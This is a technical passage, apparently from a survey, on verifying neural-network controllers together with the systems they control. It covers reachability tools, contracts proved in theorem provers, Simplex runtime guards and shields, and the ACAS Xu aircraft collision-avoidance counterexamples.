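Another way to avoid conversions is to turn the network into the same kind of object as the plant. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, did this for networks that use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), in place of relu. They look at g(t) = σ(tz), which starts at 0.5 when t = 0 and arrives at σ(z) when t = 1. On the way it obeys the equation

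dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g)

So computing a neuron's output is the same as running a small plant for one unit of imaginary time. Verisig runs all the neurons of a layer this way, jumps to the next layer and repeats. A system that alternates between smooth motion and jumps is a *hybrid system*, and tools for analyzing such systems already existed. Verisig joins the network's hybrid system to the plant's and passes the result to one of these existing tools, Flow*, which computes with Taylor models.

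They tried it on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to back up one hill to gather enough speed for the other. They wanted to prove that from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4, the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90, where hard acceleration lowers the score. They divided the range into 13 intervals and proved the claim for 12 of them, in roughly 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof failed on the remaining interval, where they found a real counterexample in which the car started at −0.6 and scored 88. Schilling and colleagues note that the method doesn't work for ReLU networks. Every extra neuron in a layer also adds variables to the hybrid system.

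CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, also uses Flow* for the plant but bounds the network with CROWN. Sasaki and colleagues describe how it combines the two symbolically. CROWN's bounds are linear formulas in the state, like u = −0.5x + e, so the tool can insert them into the Taylor models without first reducing them to a range. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar cycle of CROWN and Taylor models.

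The competition tool immrax grew out of a different idea, simulating the edges of a box, which Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) explain in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. If the plant has n state variables, they build a system with 2n variables, a lower and an upper edge for each. One simulated run of this larger system gives, at every moment, a box that contains all runs of the original. This is fast because one simulation takes the place of a calculation on sets.

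The link between state and command matters here too. Suppose the cart moves continuously, with dx/dt = u and u = −0.5x, and the box starts as [−1, 1]. A cart can cross the upper edge only from x = 1, where u = −0.5, so that edge should move inwards. A crude method would instead move the edge at the highest speed the controller commands anywhere in the box, initially +0.5, and the box would grow. Jafarpour and colleagues offer versions of their method that use only the commands at the edge, which puts it at about 0.37 after two units of time instead of 2.7.

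Boxes still can't represent links between state variables, and a newer method in immrax propagates more general polytopes. In the competition, the tool also modeled the network as updating its command continuously rather than at discrete time steps, so its proofs apply to slightly different systems than the other three tools' proofs do.

### When the enclosure is too large

Schilling and colleagues' first attempt to prove their vehicle example failed because, after ten seconds, the enclosure extended slightly outside the target region in one of the four variables. They then split the starting box into 24 smaller boxes and analysed each separately, which took about four seconds per box. Every enclosure ended inside the target region.

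Splitting works because a smaller set leaves less room for mismatched pairs of state and command, but it may only delay failure. If the cart must stay within [−1, 1], the crude tool that adds ranges fails at the first step without splitting. With four equal pieces it lasts three steps, and with a hundred it lasts eleven, because the enclosure of each piece still grows by half at every step. Jafarpour and colleagues divide the set again at each time step. With four new pieces per step, even the crude tool's enclosure would shrink by a quarter each time. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. One of the competition's aircraft models has 12 variables, and dividing each into ten parts would make a trillion pieces.

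A different remedy is to stop passing sets from step to step. For the cart, x(3) = 0.125·x(0), so a tool could bound the third state directly from the starting set. Zhang, Ruan and Xu do something similar in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* for systems without such a simple formula. Their tool, DeepNNC, unrolls the loop into one function from the starting state to the state at a chosen time. It runs the system from selected starts and uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the result can change as the start moves. Runs of the cart from −1 and 1 end at −0.125 and 0.125 after three steps. If the result changes by at most 0.125 per unit of starting position, no run that starts between them can end outside that range. When the bounds are too loose, the tool runs the system from more starts.

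This avoids accumulated error, but the guarantee depends on the constant. DeepNNC estimates it from its completed runs and multiplies by a safety factor. If the system changes more sharply somewhere between those runs, the estimate can be too low and the proof wrong. The constant can also grow exponentially with the horizon, which requires many more runs.

Tools can also work backwards from the unsafe states to the states that lead to them. Under u = −0.5x, the cart can be outside the band at the next step only if |x| is above 2 now, and above 4 one step earlier, so no start inside the band leads outside it. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, apply this method to a taxiing aircraft. They divide its possible positions and headings into cells, work out which cells the aircraft can reach from each one, and follow these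 links backwards from the unsafe cells. This identifies every start that might be dangerous, whereas a forward analysis covers one starting set. There are finitely many cells, so the search ends, and its result holds for unlimited time.

A proof can fail because the system is unsafe or because the enclosure is too loose. No tool can always tell which, because whether a nonlinear system can reach a given state is undecidable in general. Practical tools therefore also search for a run that violates the specification. CORA usually starts with random simulations. If one of them finds a violation, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because simulators make numerical errors. It attempts a proof only if the simulations find no violation.

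### One plant, one starting set, ten seconds

The main objection to verifying the network together with what it controls is that the resulting theorems are narrow. In the vehicle example, the starting box is 0.05 units wide in each position coordinate, and the allowed headings span about half a degree. The result holds for one set of equations and for ten seconds. If the vehicle starts a little further to the left or gets different tyres, somebody has to redo the proof, whereas a proof about the network alone still holds.

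Proving the property for a range of plants at once partly addresses the concern about the plant. Suppose the cart responds to each push with an unknown strength b, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k). Under u = −0.5x, the next state is (1 − 0.5b)x. This stays in the band for every b from 0 to 4, so one short proof covers all those carts. The vehicle model includes a small bounded disturbance in its acceleration for the same reason. For the starting set, engineers can cover a larger region with many boxes, with the drawback already described. If a safe run always ends back inside the starting set, the argument repeats, so the proof holds over an unlimited horizon.

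Without such an argument, the number of cycles matters as much as the number of seconds. Fifty cycles last ten seconds at five updates per second, but only one second at fifty. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that more frequent updates usually make a controller better but add cycles in which error can accumulate, so existing tools can guarantee safety for a smaller set of states. Their method handles a controller that updates continuously. It replaces the network with linear models, one for each region of the state space, and adds enough uncertainty to each to cover its difference from the network. Network verifiers can check that the uncertainty is large enough, so this closed-loop proof depends on proofs about the network alone.

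Uncertainty about the environment is harder to model when nobody knows which variables are uncertain. The cart's b has a range because someone knew that the strength of the response might vary. Seshia and colleagues concede that it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic. A model that lets other road users do anything would be safe to rely on, but it would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. Their one-line rule about minimum distance means nobody has to define a pedestrian for the network, but proving it still requires a model of how pedestrians behave. They propose that designers find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the car can check with its sensors as it drives.

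## The case for splitting the proof: contracts and runtime guards

A network verifier can analyze a network with thousands of neurons, but it cannot carry out an argument about unlimited time. A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, can handle such arguments. It checks a proof that its user builds step by step, and the proof can involve physics, sensor noise and induction. But proof assistants struggle with large networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Some researchers therefore split the proof and give each part to the tool that can handle it.

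Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network. S is the ordinary software around it, which prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs. W is the world, including the plant, the sensors and the disturbances. The goal is a property Φ of the whole, such as "the car never leaves the road". Instead of proving Φ(W(S(N))) in one go, they prove two statements:

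ψ(N)

for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

Here ψ is the contract. A network verifier can prove ψ(N), which concerns only inputs and outputs. The statement about f doesn't mention N, so the weights never enter the proof assistant. Since N is one of the functions f, the two statements together imply that the real system has the property Φ. Engineers only have to check ψ(N) again after retraining the network. If they change the tyres, they only have to redo the proof about f, provided that the same contract is still enough.

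### A car in a crosswind

The main example goes back to a 1990 proof by Boyer, Green and Moore, whose controller was ordinary code. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide, so its sideways position p must stay between −3 and 3. It has a sideways velocity v, and a crosswind w pushes it. At each step the wind shifts by some amount d, at most 1 in either direction, and the position sensor is off by some error e, at most 0.25 in either direction. The controller receives the new reading x0 and the previous reading x1, and returns a change of velocity c. With a prime for each new value, one step is:

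w' = w + d

p' = p + v + w'

x0 = p' + e'

v' = v + c

The wind can strengthen by 1 at every step without limit, so a tool that tracks the range of possible wind speeds gets a range that never stops growing. The car has no wind gauge, but p' − p = v + w', so the difference between two successive positions is how far velocity and wind together moved the car.

The contract says that whenever x0 and x1 are both at most 3.25 in size,

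|c + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25

The safety proof uses the invariant |p + v + w| < 2. The sum p + v + w is where the car would be at the next step if the wind didn't change. The wind can shift by up to 1, so the next position is less than 2 + 1 = 3 from the centre, and the car is still on the road. Each reading is off by at most 0.25, so neither exceeds 3.25 and the contract applies.

It remains to show that the invariant still holds after the step. The new sum is p' + v' + w'. Since v' = v + c and v + w' = p' − p, it equals 2p' − p + c. Replacing each position with its reading minus the error gives

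p' + v' + w' = (c + 2·x0 − x1) − 2e' + e

The bracket is under 1.25 in size, 2e' is at most 0.5 and e is at most 0.25, so the new sum is under 2. The same argument applies at every later step. A car that starts in the middle of the road, with no wind, no sideways velocity and a previous reading of 0, satisfies the invariant, so it stays on the road forever.

The formula c = x1 − 2·x0 is one controller that meets the contract. If the sensor is exact and the wind strengthens by 1 at every step, the car moves to p = 1 and stays there, while its own velocity drops by 1 per step to cancel the wind. No real car could keep doing this indefinitely, and the *Vehicle* paper calls the example a toy.

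### Joining the two proofs

The theorem about the road is in metres, but the network's inputs are not. In *Vehicle*, the car's software first rescales each reading from [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. With z0 and z1 for the rescaled readings, the contract says that if both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then

2.75 < c + 16·z0 − 8·z1 < 5.25

An engineer could write this version for the network verifier and the version in metres for the proof assistant, but then only the engineer's own algebra would connect them. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the *embedding gap*. To address it, they propose Vehicle, a language in which the user writes the contract once, in physical units. Its compiler turns the contract into queries for the network verifier Marabou, a statement for the proof assistant, and a penalty to use in training. The penalty pushes the network towards satisfying the contract but does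 not guarantee that it will, so Marabou still has to check it.

The 2026 paper connects Vehicle to four proof assistants (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and proves the car safe in each. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone swaps in a retrained network without checking it. All four proof assistants assume ψ(N) without checking Marabou's result, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's compiler could still make the final theorem false. Daggitt and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually supply certificates that a proof assistant can check. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, so the rounding problem remains.

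They also apply the method to the vancomycin dosing network, whose plant changes continuously between doses. With the constants in their published file, a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415·D, and the limit is 30, so for a current concentration C the contract amounts to

C + 0.0415·D ≤ 30

The exact peak involves exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle. The team therefore gave Marabou upper and lower bounds on the exponentials and proved in Rocq that these bounds are correct. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. To show that a network can meet such a contract, they trained one with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou verified it.

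### Contracts with more conditions

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) had already combined the two kinds of proof this way. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists every action a controller may safely take in each state. For a car following another, the list always includes full braking, but it includes coasting or accelerating only if enough room remains. Someone first proves in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, that any controller that keeps to the list is safe forever. The contract then requires the network to pick an action from the list in every state that satisfies the invariant. The network can choose among the permitted actions for comfort or fuel economy.

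Such contracts are harder to check than the crosswind car's. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions is curved, but the efficient network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight pieces, run a linear verifier, and test any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. This took between 47 and 300 seconds for the car-following networks. They also checked a network they had trained to steer an airship in gusty wind. It did very well on average, but they proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

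The 2026 paper, which Teuber co-wrote, objects that Teuber's group joined their two proofs by hand, on paper. It does this step by machine.

### Where a contract comes from

The contract for the crosswind car is a simple budget. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre of the road. The wind can use up 1 unit and the sensor errors 0.5 and 0.25, leaving 1.25 for the controller. If the sensor could be off by two thirds of a unit, its errors would use up 2 units, leaving nothing for the controller, and no controller could meet a contract of this form.

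This contract is also barely stricter than the system needs, unlike many others. Suppose a network outputs 1.3 when both readings are 0. The true positions may be −0.25 and then 0.25, which makes the new sum 0.75 + 1.3 = 2.05, and a gust of 1 then pushes the car off the road.

Finding the contract is usually the hard part. According to the *Vehicle* paper, it is likely to require deep expertise in the problem. Teuber's group avoid this by reusing envelopes that control theorists have already proved safe, but that works only where such an envelope exists. Contracts can also be long. The group's contract for networks that advise pilots has up to 112 distinct elementary conditions. Rewriting it naively could produce 39 trillion separate queries, which their method cuts to about 19,000. Only two of the eight networks met the contract, even for intruder aircraft in level flight.

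A computer can derive the contract if the rest of the system has a finite model. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a procedure that first checks that the system would be safe with perfect perception. The procedure then lists the sequences of true values and network estimates that never lead to an error. This gives the *weakest assumption*, which rules out only sequences that could lead to an error. The paper also extracts requirements on the network from this assumption, for use in training and testing.

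But a network that reads camera images never receives the true values, and nobody can list the true position for every possible image. The *Vehicle* paper therefore says its method does not yet apply easily to vision or language. One alternative is a contract that holds only with a stated probability, estimated from data.

### Enforcing the contract while the system runs

If nobody can prove ψ(N), a runtime guard can enforce it. In the crosswind car, the guard can compute x1 − 2·x0 and move the network's command to the nearest value within 1.2 of that number. The contract requires the difference to be strictly less than 1.25, so a limit of 1.2 satisfies it. If x0 = 1 and x1 = 0.5, the allowed commands run from −2.7 to −0.3, so the guard changes a command of +4 to −0.3.

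The network and the guard together form a function f that satisfies ψ by construction. The proof holds for every such f, so it covers this car with any network, including an untrained one. With an exact sensor and steady wind, a network that always output +100 would hold the car 1.2 units off centre, which is safe, though poor driving.

A guard of this kind also acts on the number the network actually produced, including any rounding error. A network with hidden behaviour that depends on the computer's precision might wrongly pass verification, but the guard would still stop any forbidden command. The guard's own arithmetic also rounds, but the error is easy to bound because the guard is only a few lines of code.

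Clipping requires a formula for the safe commands, but engineers often have only one controller they trust, such as full braking. The *Simplex architecture*, first developed for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment, uses such a controller as a fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

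The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still keep the system safe. For example, a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate the car at up to 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel 2.0 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. So the monitor has to switch to full braking when the gap is about 27.8 metres. If it waits until 25 metres, the network could make a crash unavoidable before the next check.

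Nesti and colleagues combined a neural network with a monitor and a safe controller in two systems, a pendulum that a rotating arm keeps upright and a small rover with a camera and lidar. The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and safe controller run in an isolated part of the same chip, so the safe controller can take over if the network's output is late or an attacker gets into Linux. For the pendulum, they used a Lyapunov function to calculate a region from which the safe controller can recover. The rover's surroundings are harder to model mathematically, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The fallback prevented faults caused by the network in both systems, but only the pendulum's switching rule comes from a mathematical analysis of recovery.

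### Shields

A *shield* blocks individual unsafe actions and otherwise lets the controller act as usual. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may do damage while it learns. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

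A computer works out which actions are safe by treating control as a game against the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids errors forever, whatever the environment does.

For example, a cart must stay on a row of seven squares, numbered −3 to 3. At each step the controller moves it by −1, 0 or +1, and then the wind moves it by −1, 0 or +1. On square 3, only −1 is safe, because the wind can then push the cart back to 3 but no further. On square 2, the controller can choose −1 or 0. On squares −3 and −2, the same rules apply with the signs reversed. On the three middle squares, the shield allows all three moves.

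If the wind can now move the cart by up to 2 squares, even the best move from square 3 can end on square 4, so square 3 is unsafe. The wind can also push a cart from square 2 onto square 3, so square 2 is unsafe too. The computer keeps removing squares this way until none are left. This shows, before anyone builds a shield, that no shield can protect this cart.

The environment may also behave randomly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool for small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent has to cross slippery ground without ending up in lava. The tool generates a model from the simulator, calculates the probability of disaster and builds a shield for a threshold the user sets. It does this once, before training. This is convenient with a simulator, whose rules are available as code. For a real plant, someone has to supply the model, and *Safe Reinforcement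 Learning via Shielding* lists an abstraction of the environment among its assumptions.

### What a guard costs

A guard doesn't have to make a system perform worse, though engineers often assume it will. Oh (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that if the guard is permissive enough, a learner that trains and operates behind it can reach the same long-run performance as the best safe controller. In simulated robot tasks, the guarded learners broke no safety rules during training and ended up performing as well as the unguarded ones or better. The theorem's benchmark is the best *safe* controller, so a controller that takes risks could still perform better.

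The condition about permissiveness matters in practice because permissive guards take more computation. In the braking example, a monitor could switch whenever the gap falls below 60 metres. That rule is safe at any speed up to 29 metres per second and takes almost no computation, but at 5 metres per second the car needs a gap of little more than 2 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds the same trade-off in Simplex systems. Many of these systems use a fixed ellipsoid of recoverable states. A small processor can check it quickly, but it leaves out many states from which a nonlinear system could still recover. A monitor can instead calculate where the system might go next, but this may take too long for a real-time controller.

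Switching causes its own problems. Near the boundary, a guard may turn on and off many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Nesti's group warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. A common remedy is to hand control back to the network only once the system is well inside the safe region, which means using the network less.

### When the assumptions fail

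A contract proof and a guard depend on the same model of the world. On ice, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The monitor would still switch to the safe controller only when the gap was down to 27.8 metres, too late for that controller to prevent a crash.

A guard can also share a faulty sensor with the network. Suppose every reading in the crosswind car is 2.5 too high. A network that follows c = x1 − 2·x0 will then hold the car 2.5 units to one side in steady wind, and a gust can take it off the road. The guard would pass every command, because each one satisfies the contract for the readings the guard receives.

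So the system also has to check its assumptions as it runs, for example by comparing two independent sensors. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that this is not always possible. Some assumptions concern physical quantities that no sensor measures, some concern the future, and some take too long to check.

### Systems that contain foundation models

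Zheng's group wants to use contracts and guards for machines that contain *foundation models*, which are large models trained on broad data, such as image and text models. Nobody can verify such a model as a whole, and the group argues that this shouldn't be required before using it. They would separate what the model can do from what it is authorized to do. Researchers are trying similar guards on software agents.

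In the proposed *Foundation Model Assurance Stack*, the foundation model helps build a *symbolic world model* rather than controlling the machine directly. The world model is an explicit record of the objects around the machine, their positions and relations, and how uncertain each entry is. In one drone-landing system, for example, a perception network's output is converted into statements with probabilities, and a separate program uses them to assess safety before the drone lands.

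Engineers can write contracts about pedestrians and distances instead of pixels. They test the system against those contracts, prove what they can about its parts and the connections between them, and use the results to build monitors. During operation, a Simplex layer lets the learned system act only while its assumptions appear to hold. Otherwise, the layer blocks the action or switches to a verified safe controller.

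Foundation models can also help write the contracts. The tool TARGET uses one to translate traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and generates driving tests from it. Zheng and colleagues insist that wherever correctness has a formal definition, an independent program must check a model's output. Such a program can find a contradiction or a type error, but it cannot check whether a formula captures what the people who wrote "maintain a safe distance" meant. Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck and also rely on human review and tests.

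The paper is a research agenda and does not test the whole stack on a machine. Some of the stack would rest on measurement instead of proof. For example, engineers would use tests to choose the level of uncertainty at which the monitor steps in, and the paper says that such thresholds are not formal guarantees.

The world model may also be wrong. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planner can meet every contract and the monitor can find no violation while the car drives towards that person. Zheng's group propose that each entry in the world model carry evidence of where it came from and when it is valid, so that later components can judge how much to rely on it. This helps with doubtful entries, but not with a missed pedestrian, because there is no entry to assess.

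## Does a proof about the network carry over? The aircraft collision avoidance networks

The 45 aircraft networks that Reluplex checked in 2017 are the best-studied case in which researchers later examined the whole system. Most of the network-level properties hold, but the same networks can still steer an aircraft into a near-collision in the closed loop.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and once a second gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

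The original design is a lookup table. Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the own aircraft, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million combinations, the table holds a score for every advisory. Engineers compute such scores by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule for two similar tables:

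Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s. R is the immediate reward, which penalizes near-collisions, alerts and reversals. T is the probability that s′ is the next state, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ discounts future rewards. So the scores already take the motion of the aircraft into account, but only as an average over possible futures, weighted by probability. The advisory with the best score can still lead to a collision in an unlikely future.

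The table's 600 million scores take up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics have room for perhaps 120 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to imitate the table in 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training minimizes the average error in the scores, but a tiny error can change which advisory scores highest. They therefore used a larger penalty for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. With this change, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% before.

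One large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so the developers used 45 small networks instead, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. The networks that verification researchers use have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

### What the network-level proofs cover

The team behind Reluplex wrote ten properties for these networks, which became a standard benchmark. The third concerns what should happen "if the intruder is directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship", as Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, quote it. (The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system.) The exact statement is that if

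1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

then "clear of conflict" does not get the best score. Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ the intruder's direction in radians from straight ahead, ψ its relative heading (π would be exactly opposite), and the speeds are in feet per second. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applies, in under eight hours altogether.

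But two aircraft at the same height that meet these conditions approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second. Even from 1,800 feet, they are within 500 feet of each other about two thirds of a second later. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about 12 feet, so a near-collision is unavoidable in every such encounter. The proof shows that the network orders a turn, but the turn comes too late to prevent the near-collision. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks" that ought to hold, and nobody intended this one as a guarantee of safety.

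Reluplex found counterexamples to two of the ten properties. One of these properties failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. Reluplex also timed out on two other properties, one for 4 of the 45 networks and the other for the only network tested.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole system prevents near-collisions under easy conditions. In their model, the sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The other aircraft obeys every advisory immediately and exactly, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, because real sensors are noisy and real intruders turn, but they make a counterexample more worrying, because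 an intruder that flies straight and is tracked perfectly is about the easiest case such a system has to handle.

The method builds on an idea from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), in which Jia and Rinard round a network's inputs to a grid before the network runs. If there are only a few inputs, a verifier can then run the network on every grid point and check the outputs. The network's size and design hardly matter because the verifier doesn't have to reason about layers or neurons. Jia and Rinard used this to verify properties of the network itself, while Bak and Tran round the state of the two aircraft and apply the idea to the closed loop.

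The search starts from near-collisions and works backward in time. One starting set might be a small group of near-collision states in which the last advisory was "strong right". For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so the program can calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. The set of earlier states covers multiple grid cells. For each cell and each of the five possible previous advisories, the program runs the network for that advisory and keeps the cell only if the network outputs "strong right" there. It then goes back another second from the cells it has kept.

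If no cells are left, that set of near-collisions cannot happen. But if the program reaches a cell in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles, the edge of the system's range), it has found a path from a valid start to a near-collision. Searching backward saves work because most branches end without reaching such a cell. A forward search would have to begin with every possible encounter, including the great majority in which the aircraft never come close.

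A path in the rounded system may not exist in the original one, so the program takes a starting point from the path and replays the encounter with unrounded inputs. If the aircraft miss each other, the program makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a near-collision in the original system.

For the full range of speeds, they began with a coarse grid. Only relative position matters, so they could assume that the intruder is flying due east. Four squares of 500 feet cover the near-collision circle. There are 11 bands of own speed, 12 bands of intruder speed, 240 headings and five previous advisories, and the aircraft can either stay at the same height or be losing their vertical separation. That gives

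4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

sets to check. The attempt at a proof didn't get far. Whatever order the program searched the sets in, it usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also happened with the original, unrounded networks.

### The collisions

In the most troubling example, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second comes up behind the own aircraft, which is flying at 114. The own aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks correctly output "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds. Then, with the intruder still 54,500 feet away, they switch to right-turn advisories, which continue for most of the next minute. The turns bring the own aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two pass within 254 feet of each other. The published starting values show that if both aircraft had flown straight, they would have missed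 each other by about 4,300 feet.

Reluplex correctly proved property 6, one of the ten network-level properties, in 50 hours for the network that ordered the first right turn, but the proof does not cover this encounter. In words, the property says that the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. The formula is much narrower. It covers only intruders that fly in almost exactly the opposite direction, within a range of 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. When the network ordered the turn, the distance, direction and speeds were all within the property's ranges, but the headings differed by 17 degrees.

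In another example, a 159-second run, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision. The switch happens exactly when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, where the angle the network receives jumps between +180 and −180 degrees, the two ends of its range. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause. If so, one remedy would be to give the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump.

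In a third case, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but their own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might have prevented this case.

### Where the search found none

In most of the early counterexamples, the own aircraft was slow and the intruder was fast, so Bak and Tran tried the proof again with the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This time the proof succeeded. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a near-collision in the rounded system.

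When they lowered the range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed again, and a finer grid led to a real counterexample at 964.1. It is only just a violation, since the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation and the limit is 500. Still, the system did bring them together. The own aircraft had spent the previous 70 seconds turning right, and if both had flown straight on, they would have been about 56,000 feet apart by then.

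The proof for fast aircraft has several limits. The first is that nearly all of the speeds it covers are above the top speed in the current ACAS Xu standard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives that top speed as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second.

The model also checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the danger circle, which is 1,000 feet wide, in half a second, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets. (The counterexamples don't have this problem, since a near-collision at a check is a near-collision.)

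The theorem is about the rounded system, so it doesn't automatically cover an aircraft that uses the unrounded state. A simple solution is for the aircraft's software to round the state in the same way before it runs a network. The proof then applies to the system that is actually flying, though its advice is usually slightly worse. Bak and Tran point out that such a system behaves like a large lookup table.

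### What random simulation finds

Since simulation had been the usual way to test the system, Bak and Tran compared their search with it. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same easy conditions, with starting values spread evenly over the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights and were losing their separation, the average was 0.07, or seven near-collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none.

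Simulation did show that the system could fail at the same height, but it gave a poor idea of where:

| Most extreme speed in any near-collision (feet per second) | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same height | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Slowest intruder, same height | 927.6 | 390.1 |
| Fastest own aircraft, losing vertical separation | 343.0 | 964.1 |

An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded, very wrongly, that the system is safe whenever the own aircraft flies faster than 500 feet per second. But simulation is easy to set up and can include noise and pilots who react late, both of which the backward search leaves out.

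### Forward analyses of the same networks

Other groups had already analysed the closed loop forwards, as CORA and JuliaReach do. Clavière and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), used the five networks for aircraft at the same height. There are only five possible commands, so they could keep a separate box of states for each one and preserve the link between state and command. The result is sound, but the boxes are loose. According to *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, the method proved safety for only 75% of the starting area when the intruder approached from the side.

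The second group used star sets, which fit more tightly, and proved safety in all ten encounters they chose. They also paired each set with the advisory that produced it. In their worked example, where every set allows two advisories, this pairing leaves 512 sets after ten steps instead of 781,250. Of their two tools, nnenum took an average of 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours.

The ten proofs of safety are consistent with the collisions these networks cause, because the proofs cover different encounters. Each proof fixes both speeds and the headings, and allows the own aircraft to start anywhere in a box 10,000 feet long and 400 feet wide. For example, in the test with an intruder coming from behind, the speeds are 900 and 463 feet per second, far from the 1,100 and 114 of the collision. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that their tests do not cover the whole state space.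 Their model also updates the advisory every two seconds instead of every second, so it isn't quite the same system.

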